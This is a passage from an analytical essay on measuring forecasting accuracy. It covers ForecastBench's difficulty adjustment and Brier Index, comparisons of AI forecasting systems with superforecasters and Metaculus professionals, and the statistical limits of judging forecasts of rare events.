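| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that adjustment beats a plain average when forecasters answer different questions. Some of the simulated scenarios were made deliberately difficult by including questions on which the market's errors were a poor guide to how hard other forecasters found them. But simulated forecasters may behave more predictably than real ones. FRI separately checked real rankings and found them fairly stable after 50 days of forecasts, when about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stayed there. FRI waits that long before listing a new model.

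The adjustment assumes that if the market does 0.10 worse on one set of questions than on another, other forecasters of unchanged skill will do 0.10 worse too. Dominus tested this on real forecasts of market questions and found that the average forecaster did only about 0.067 worse. Because the method still subtracts the full 0.10, an average forecaster who gets the harder set gains about 0.033 without being more skilled.

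Caution could explain part of this. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether the market was nearly right or badly wrong, so a large market error makes that forecaster look better by comparison. A large error alone also doesn't show that a question was harder in advance, because the market may just have been unlucky. Dominus therefore also sorted questions by how far the market price was from 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. Forecasters again did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. Their score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

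An adjusted score still depends on the mix of questions, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every time and faces only questions that the market prices at 50%. The forecaster ties with the market on every question and gets an adjusted index of 72.3, using the August average difficulty. If the market instead prices every question at 2%, and 2% of the events happen, the same forecaster's index is 44.6. Both results fairly describe how the forecaster did relative to the market, but neither measures general skill.

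The problem is small for the best-known comparison, between AI systems and superforecasters. Strong forecasters' results depend less on how certain the market was. Among the 90 entries that Dominus could not show to be worse than the market, the difference between the most and least certain groups was 0.013 rather than 0.035. The superforecasters had answered relatively few near-certain questions and more with middling prices, and these two effects nearly cancelled. Correcting for the mix of questions slightly improved their average difference from the market, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

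This check covers only market questions. The comparison on dataset questions relies on fixed effects. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues describe this comparison as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment, whose superforecasters are being compared, makes the same point about later AI systems but accepts that the adjustment is a serious attempt to make up for the lack of shared questions.

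Language models are also hard to use as links in such a chain because their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a language model without access to news does well on questions from 2024 and badly on questions from 2026. A fixed-effects model can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of the language model's older information. If it attributes the decline to harder questions, newer language models that answered only the 2026 questions will get too much credit. FRI limits this problem by excluding language models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Those it includes can still be missing up to a year of news, so some bias towards newer models could remain.

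A new set of questions answered by both superforecasters and current models would help more than a better adjustment formula. Evaluators could then compare the two groups' scores directly and adjust only the older results.

### What the Brier Index changes

FRI adopted the Brier Index in March 2026 because few readers know what a Brier score of 0.086 means. Superforecasters had that score at the time, and it converts to an index of 70.6. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that a forecaster would get the same score by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

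The original announcement also claimed that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and published a correction on March 5. Applying a curved function to scores can change which forecast has the best expected score, even if it keeps the scores in the same order.

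The error is easiest to see with one question, where the index is 100 × (1 − |forecast − outcome|). If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% gives an index of 70 when the event happens and 30 when it doesn't, or 58 on average. A forecast of 100% gives 100 or 0, which averages 70. A forecaster can therefore raise their expected index by exaggerating.

The incentive to exaggerate fades quickly as the number of questions grows, because FRI averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Luck changes the average over many independent questions only slightly, and the square root is close to a straight line over a small range. FRI calculated that with ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best forecast is very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores models on hundreds of questions, and the correction left its rankings unchanged. If FRI had taken the square root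 of each question's score and then averaged, the incentive would have remained however many questions there were.

The square root also stretches differences between good scores. Improving from 0.25 to 0.24 adds one point to the index, while improving from 0.02 to 0.01 adds four. A benchmark full of near-certain questions will therefore show larger gaps on this scale for the same difference in Brier score. Projections change too. In early 2026, a straight-line trend in Brier scores implied that language models would match superforecasters in March 2027, while a straight line in the index implied May 2027. FRI called the shift an artifact of how it extrapolates. (It reported likely parity in July 2026, before either date.)

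A more serious problem for readers is that the published index changes when a forecaster's results don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. FRI adds the average question difficulty back to everyone's score, and Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in that average as more questions resolved.

| Market questions | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
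|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Market price's index | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters beat the market by the same 0.017 on both dates, but their lead in index points shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 because the square root stretches differences less when scores are worse. Comparisons on a single date remain valid, since FRI adds the same amount to everyone's score. But a reader who compared the superforecasters' April index with an AI system's August index would credit the humans with almost five points too many.

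ForecastBench's historical data can also mislead, because the leaderboard file lists Brier scores until March 4, 2026 and index values afterwards under the same column names. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market, −0.017 here, and marking on the leaderboard the score that a forecaster would get by copying the market price. Both would make index values much easier to interpret.

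### Why difficulty has to be judged in advance

Removing easy questions by keeping only the events that surprised people would reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a financial crisis has a 10% chance each year, and an honest forecaster says 10% every year while an alarmist says 60%. If only the years with a crisis are scored, the alarmist gets the better score.

| | Honest forecaster (10%) | Alarmist (60%) |
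|---|---|---|
| Brier score in crisis years | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Brier score in other years | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Expected score over all years | 0.09 | 0.34 |

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that checking forecasts only after a crisis can make an alarmist look better than even a perfect forecaster. The paper simulates 10,000 observations of a quantity that is partly predictable. The perfect forecaster knew everything predictable about it, while an "extremist" had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the observations, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of observations, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

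Public discussion often judges forecasters only by the disasters that happened. Lerch and colleagues describe how economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. A single disaster can't show whether a forecaster who gave it a low probability was wrong, because a calibrated forecaster will sometimes give low probabilities to events that happen.

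Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the same effect with supermarket sales. On any day, some products sell nothing. The forecast for each of these was above zero, since nobody predicts negative sales, so they all look overestimated even if the forecasts were calibrated. Tichy avoids this by grouping cases by the forecast rather than the outcome, as in an ordinary calibration check.

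The same rule applies to choosing hard questions for a forecasting record. Suppose a market gives 20% to each of 100 events and 20 of them happen. An evaluator who defines hard questions as those the market got wrong will keep only the 20 events that happened. On those, the market scores 0.64, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 and someone who always says 90% scores 0.01. Over all 100 questions, the market scores 0.16 and the person who always says 90% scores 0.65. The evaluator should select questions by their market price when the forecasts were made, which would keep all 100 regardless of outcome.

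ForecastBench also uses the market's error after the outcome, but this is safe because it subtracts the error rather than using it to select questions. The amount subtracted on a market question doesn't depend on the forecast, so reporting an honest probability still gives the best expected score. Every question stays in the average, so an alarmist's false alarms in all the other years count against the gain from a crisis year.

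Evaluators who care mainly about extreme events can ask in advance for the probability that, say, losses will exceed a dangerous level, and score the answer every year, whether or not losses exceed it. For forecasts that give a whole range of possible values, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules. These can be thought of as an average of Brier scores for many thresholds, such as a 5%, 10% or 20% fall in the stock market, with more weight on the thresholds that matter most. The evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the outcomes and include the quiet years as well as the disasters.

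## How good are language-model forecasters once difficulty is taken into account?

The best language-model forecasters are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, where teams of bots and professional forecasters answered the same questions in 2026 and got almost the same scores. ForecastBench's results agree, although they rely on human forecasts from July 2024. Researchers know much less about how accurate these systems are without a market price to start from.

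### The 2024 claims

Researchers were already claiming in 2024, on much weaker evidence, that language models could rival human forecasters. Halawi and colleagues called their paper *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, and Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety went further with *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Phan's system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd, but only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Luck could explain either gap, because if the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 0.1, a gap of 0.01 in their Brier scores would be unremarkable over 177 questions.

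Both teams had tested their systems on questions that had already resolved. Paleka and colleagues examined several datasets of such questions and found that the answers could leak to a model in more than one way, including through search engines. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned a misdated page and an article about how the Electoral College works. A filter can catch the misdated page, but the article really was old. It ranked highly only because the search engine had learned to connect January 6 with the events of 2021.

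Training data were another possible source. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about anything after October 2023, in line with its official cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. (It might have guessed, since newspapers were discussing a possible meeting in October.)

Some questions could have resolved only one way. Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could not resolve No before 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi's questions and at least 10% of those in another dataset. A model that knows it is being tested after such a question resolved can deduce the answer, which people forecasting while the question was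 open could not do. If a model would otherwise score 0.20 on these questions, answering them perfectly would improve its average score by 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second.

The models could also copy human forecasts. Many test questions came from prediction markets where people had been betting for months, so the crowd's probability might appear in the training data or in search results. A model that repeated this probability would match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own.

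Paleka and colleagues showed that the models might have exploited these flaws, but not that they did. Tests on future events prevent the first two problems but still allow copying.

### ForecastBench's parity result

ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which manages the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

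Superforecasters still ranked first overall, so FRI tested whether their lead over each system could be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally treat a gap as real.

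These results show that any remaining gap between the systems and superforecasters is too small for the benchmark to detect. The two may still not be equal, because a slightly worse system would often get a p-value of 0.15 too.

Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and FRI said it was the first model to do so. In August, Cassi had a Brier Index of 76.6 on these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting than dataset questions because they often need judgment about new, one-off events.

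Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is small compared with the uncertainty. Dominus calculated that Cassi's adjusted Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' score was 0.017 better than the market's, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi therefore leads by 0.005, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the interval for that lead runs from about −0.02 to +0.03. The superforecasters' estimate rests on only 57 resolved questions, so collecting more AI forecasts can't narrow that interval much.

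The evidence that AI systems match superforecasters is stronger on dataset questions. FRI says the systems drew level in May, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters by July on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions. Some of the 17 may yet fall below them. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March, but three had slipped below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

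FRI cautioned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time, and that the ranking could change as more questions resolve. It also said that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's reply a week later, *Not So Fast*, objects that FRI compared AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. According to Good Judgment, about eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 on even its most basic client projects. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes similar doubts that some superforecasters had raised before the July announcement.

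The objection about teamwork is a good one, because FRI's result concerns the median of a small group of superforecasters answering many questions quickly, and a well-organized team would probably do better. The age of the human forecasts matters less on market questions, because ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the market at the time. The result would still be biased if the accuracy of markets had changed since 2024. More accurate prices would make it harder for the AI systems to beat the market by 0.02 than it was for the superforecasters, and less accurate prices would make it easier.

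Good Judgment also disputes FRI's description of market questions. One of FRI's examples was "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", which a forecaster can largely answer from sports statistics. Good Judgment says such questions are dataset questions "in market clothing" and that its clients usually ask about situations with much less data.

FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement on November 19.

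### What do the systems add to the market price?

ForecastBench puts a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, so a system can get a good score by repeating it. GPT-4.5 seems to have done roughly this. ForecastBench's team, quoted by Good Judgment, found that the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

In an August 2026 forum post, Dominus measured how much the price helps. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which have no search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. Across 30 pairs of runs, including the price improved the median score by about 16 index points.

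| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models barely beat a forecaster who always says 50%. They did better when given the price, but nearly all of their lead over that forecaster came from other people's forecasts, and they would have done better still by copying the price instead of adjusting it. These models had to answer from memory, so their score of 51.5 is weak evidence about systems that can read the news.

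Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. With so many tests, some entries would look significantly better or worse by luck, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

Dominus describes this as losing to the price in the prompt, but the test used the price from the day forecasts were due. That price was newer and more accurate, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would seem to lose to the market. Over thousands of questions, the loss could be large enough to put it among the 442. The test also can't show that nobody beat the older price. A simpler comparison with the older price still favors the market, since 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it.

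A system that loses to the market can still improve a forecast that combines the two. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically off by 0.10 and the system's by 0.12, and that their errors are unrelated. These errors add 0.01 to the market's expected Brier score and 0.0144 to the system's. The average of the two forecasts is typically off by only 0.078, which adds 0.006. A client who already has the market price therefore needs to know how much adding the system's forecast improves accuracy, as well as whether the system beats the market alone.

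We also can't tell from the forecasts how each system produced them. Dominus found that 67% of one leading entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, as were at least 41% of the forecasts from each of five others in the top 30. These systems could have copied the price, or they could have reached similar numbers independently because the questions were easy. Half of the forecasts were on near-certain questions, and if the price is 1%, any sensible forecaster will end up close to it. The humans could also use market prices, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

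The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024, in a test that Good Judgment summarizes in *Not So Fast*. The AI system did about as well as the market. Its explanation for one 2026 forecast included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

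Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was, for a time, below 90%. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast beats a 92% forecast by only 0.006 in Brier score, and a single decision can't show that such confidence was justified.

The November 2026 elections were a harder test for superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 races the day before the vote, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. The superforecasters had been more confident than Polymarket that Democrats would win Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and Democrats won all four. Those races account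 for 0.012 of the 0.015 lead. The four wins may all reflect the same national swing, in which case the result is closer to one successful judgment than to four.

### Bots and professionals on the same questions

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments need no difficulty adjustment, because bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus kept their forecasts hidden so the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined the Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, taking each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions.

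The bot team's score is a peer score with the Pro team as its only competitor, so zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots gave 72% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots would score −10.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
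| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Over the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the Pros. In Metaculus's Q2 2025 result, the Pros' lead was extremely unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.00001). If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 65% when the Pros gave it 80%.

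In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that the Pros were beating the bots "by a large margin". That claim was out of date by September, when Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the gap had almost closed in the next comparison.

Metaculus released the latest result on December 1. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wide enough that either side could really be several points better.

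The spring result was also sensitive to a few surprises. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the bots gave a surprising outcome a 20% chance and the Pros gave it 5%, the bots would outscore the Pros by 139 points on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that would move the result by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between them.

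Easy questions could make the bot and Pro teams look closer than they are, since both would give nearly the same forecasts on them. The published intervals imply that the gap between the teams typically varied by about 42 points from question to question in Q2 2025 but by only 18 in Spring 2026. Easier questions would reduce this variation, but so would bots whose forecasts had become more like the Pros'.

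In the summer, a second team, made from all 274 bots, scored −12.08 against the Pros. If most questions had been too easy to distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones, this team should have come close to the Pros too. The questions were hard enough to reveal this gap, so the top ten bots' near-tie with the Pros reflects real skill.

Individual bots are still somewhat behind the Pros. In Spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and Pros took nine of the top ten places in a ranking of individuals. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Forecasts bought from a single AI company are therefore likely to be slightly worse than the bot team's.

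The design of the system around the model also matters. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give many models the same prompt and a news summary. At least one of these bots had finished in the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in Spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news and web search for each question, then combined the results of repeated runs. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems.

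### The Metaculus Cups

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cups, seasonal contests open to everyone, with about 50 questions each. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans came first and second in the Spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

On August 20, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the top human's 621, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and has since changed his mind. But he compares the Cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots and humans are equal. Metaculus (2026) lists the Fall Cup as running until January 1, 2027, so it has no final result yet.

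Rankings are hard to interpret because entrants answer different numbers of questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring Cup, in the top 3%, but most of the entrants it beat had answered few questions. Among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

### Which questions suit the models?

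Metaculus breaks down its team results by question type. The bots improved on all three main types between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, and they moved ahead of the Pros on numeric questions.

| Question type | Questions in Spring 2026 | Bot team, Q2 2025 | Bot team, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

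Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight, because the samples are small. But the figures fit ForecastBench's results, where AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions before market questions. On both numeric and dataset questions, a forecaster can do well by looking up a lot of data and working out how much the numbers usually change.

De Neufville thinks this capacity for research is the systems' main advantage. He says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. The systems also sometimes make mistakes that a careful person might not, such as failing to read web pages that depend on JavaScript, misapplying probability, or relying too heavily on their own reasoning.

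Fewer results are broken down by difficulty. Dominus' comparison of market questions, described earlier, found that the stronger entries did only slightly better relative to the market when its price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%. Those entries include both humans and machines, so the comparison doesn't show whether Cassi's advantage comes from contested questions or from nearly settled ones. FRI could answer this by publishing separate scores for each price range.

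Language models are known to be weak at conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that FRI tested models on these about a year before his November essay and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark.

Parity may also reflect a limit on how predictable events are. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most forecasting resembles predicting next month's weather. If the favorite in a match has a 60% chance of winning, even a far more intelligent forecaster can't do much better than to forecast 60%. On this view, AI systems will become only slightly better at forecasting than the best humans, however capable they are at other things.

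This would explain why the top bots and the Pros are so close. But a tie between two forecasters doesn't show that either has reached the limit, since both could be missing the same information. The argument would gain support if scores on contested questions stopped improving over the next few years even as models got much stronger.

### How luck picks winners

The top entry in a large competition is usually good and lucky. Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasters can increase their chance of winning by gambling on an event that affects many questions. Suppose Party A and Party B are equally likely to win an election, and each of 20 policies has a 90% chance of passing if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes A will win and gives every policy 90%.

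| | First party wins | Second party wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler is much worse on average but wins half the time. If some entrants gamble on each party, one of them will always finish ahead of the honest forecaster. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because a model overconfident about the election will produce the same forecasts.

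Luck could account for a lot of Cassi's lead over the market. Dominus could not show that 90 of the 527 entries were worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, and luck affected their scores as much as it affected Cassi's, the best of them would be expected to look about 0.022 better. Cassi's actual lead is 0.022. (The entries shared many questions, and therefore some of their luck, so the expected figure should be somewhat lower.)

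Dominus argues that Cassi deserves a separate test, without a correction for the other entries, because FRI had named it before the analysis. On that test, Cassi beat the market with a p-value of 0.004. But FRI named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and that ranking was based partly on the same questions. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom FRI had chosen as its human reference from the start. Their p-value was 0.017.

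Better evidence of Cassi's skill comes from other competitions. It finished sixth of 173 bots in Metaculus' spring tournament and was fourth among all entrants, human and machine, in the August standings of the Summer Cup. Mantic's bot finished fourth in the spring tournament and was fifth in the same Summer Cup standings. Preseen had two bots in the spring tournament's top five and finished third in the Spring Cup. Luck alone rarely puts the same few companies near the top of several contests, although the same luck can help a company in contests held in the same months.

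Metaculus reduces the problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another. In Spring 2026, it picked the ten best-performing bots on questions the Pros hadn't answered, then compared them with the Pros on the other 99. A bot's luck on the first set should not carry over to the second, unless one event affected both.

### What trading profits can show

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a finished system by letting it trade on live prediction markets. A trader profits only by disagreeing with the price and being right often enough to cover the fees, so copying the market earns nothing. Profit is therefore a good test of whether a system can forecast better than the market, which is unclear from ForecastBench's market scores.

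Near-certain questions can also make a trading record look better than it should. Suppose a trader buys contracts at 95 cents on events that really have a 95% chance. Each purchase earns 5 cents if the event happens and loses 95 cents if it doesn't, so the expected profit is zero. Yet the trader has a 36% chance of making 20 such purchases without a loss. The risk shows up in the record only when an event doesn't happen, and that loss cancels the profit from 19 successes.

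Large profits can also come from large risks. If 10,000 people each bet everything they have on each of ten fair coin flips, about ten of them will multiply their money by 1,024. People will hear about those ten, but not about the other 9,990. A forecasting company that runs many accounts, or many versions of its system, can produce a success story in the same way.

Even a real profit may not show much skill at forecasting. A bot that reads an announcement seconds before other traders can make money without predicting anything a month ahead. It can also profit from badly priced contracts in neglected markets, where beating the price is easy. Paleka and colleagues therefore ask for results by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts were made. A company could make its record convincing by naming its accounts in advance and publishing the price and stake of every trade, including trades from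 accounts that lost money.

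## What can a track record show about rare events?

A track record of ordinary length can't show whether a rare catastrophe has a 1% chance or a 0.1% chance. Suppose one forecaster has studied a danger carefully and correctly gives it a 1% chance each year. Another knows nothing about it and says 0% because dramatic things rarely happen. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe. If they do, the careful forecaster will have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, and the ignorant one will have a perfect score of zero.

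### How many questions would it take?

An evaluator can learn more from a long list of different rare events. Suppose the events are independent and each has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster gives every event 1% and another gives 0.1%. The table shows the 1% forecaster's lead on each question.

| Lead of the 1% forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
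| If it doesn't | −0.0001 | −0.009 |
| Expected lead per question | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.0018 | 0.230 |
| Questions needed for a lead of two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,070 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. Evaluators commonly treat a lead of two standard errors as too large to be luck. Under the Brier score, the expected lead reaches two standard errors when n = (2 × 0.00179 ÷ 0.000081)², or about 2,000. Even then, about half of all records would show a smaller lead by chance.

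At 20 questions a year, collecting 2,000 would take a century. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies to Nassim Taleb and other critics who doubt that superforecasting works for extreme events. By its summary, these critics think people may have to wait centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated about such events. That is only a mild exaggeration for a 1% event and a tenfold disagreement.

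An unbroken run of No answers also has to be long to rule out a small probability. If each event has a 1% chance, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 300 events will happen. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 questions without an event to reject 1% at the conventional 5% level, and about 3,000 to reject 0.1%. Rejecting 1% doesn't show that 0.1% is correct, because 300 questions without an event are also compatible with 0.5% or 0.01%.

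One event is worth many quiet questions. When an event happens, the 1% forecaster gains so much in total log score that the 0.1% forecaster needs 254 quiet questions to catch up. But a single disaster barely changes an average. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 10%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.98 and 0.81. Over a 1,000-question record, having said 1% instead of 10% worsens the average by only 0.00017, a hundredth of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market on ForecastBench. A client who compared averages would never notice it. (One disaster doesn't prove that 10% was the better forecast either, because of the forecaster's dilemma.)

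### Questions with a common cause

These calculations assume that the events are independent, but disasters often share causes. A war between major powers, for example, would raise the chance of both a financial crisis and a famine. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then n questions tell an evaluator about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 2,000 questions count as 95, and no number of questions can count as more than 100. For events with a 1% chance, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one of them happens, the chance of any other rises to 2%. That is a modest link by the standards of real crises.

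Correlation between questions reduces the information in a track record less when it stays within groups. Suppose 2,000 questions fall into 100 unrelated groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group. They count as about 300 independent questions. An evaluator who wants a longer record of rare events therefore gains more from adding questions about unrelated dangers than from asking about the same danger in another 50 countries.

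### Does a different score help?

The log score needs about half as many questions as the Brier score in the example above. Under either score, the winner depends only on how many events happen. Over 1,000 questions, the 1% forecaster beats the 0.1% forecaster under the log score if at least four events happen, and under the Brier score if at least six do. Luck can make the wrong forecaster win:

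| True chance of each event | Wrong winner, Brier score | Wrong winner, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% of the time | 1% of the time |
| 0.1% | 0.06% of the time | 2% of the time |

Forecasters who underestimate a danger are therefore more likely to win by luck under the Brier score, and those who exaggerate it under the log score. If underestimating is the worse mistake, that is a good reason to prefer the log score, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest for forecasts of extreme events. But platforms limit how extreme a forecast can be, to avoid infinite penalties. Metaculus' minimum is 0.1%, so its scores can't distinguish a forecaster who believes 0.1% from one who believes 0.001%.

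No proper scoring rule can reliably detect errors about extreme outcomes when forecasters predict the size of an event, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a forecast can be badly wrong about the extremes and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, which is the best possible. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) raises the same doubt and instead proposes checking calibration separately for extreme outcomes.

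Some forecasters estimate a probability by running a simulation many times and counting how often the event happens. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) shows that the Brier score can favor simulations that never produce a rare event over simulations that give it the correct probability. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a weather center runs 50 simulations, each with the correct 1% chance of producing it. The share of simulations with the event can be 0%, 2% or higher by chance. This random variation raises the expected score to 0.0101, which is worse than the 0.0100 for simulations that never produce the event. Ferro's correction subtracts z(1 − z)/49 from each score, where z is the share of the 50 simulations that produced the event. Correct simulations then have the best expected score.

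Weather forecasters have also designed scores specifically for rare events. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, start from two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of events that the forecaster warned about, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-events on which the forecaster gave a warning. Both usually fall towards zero as events get rarer, so neither says much about very rare ones. The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) avoids this by comparing their logarithms:

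SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] ÷ [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

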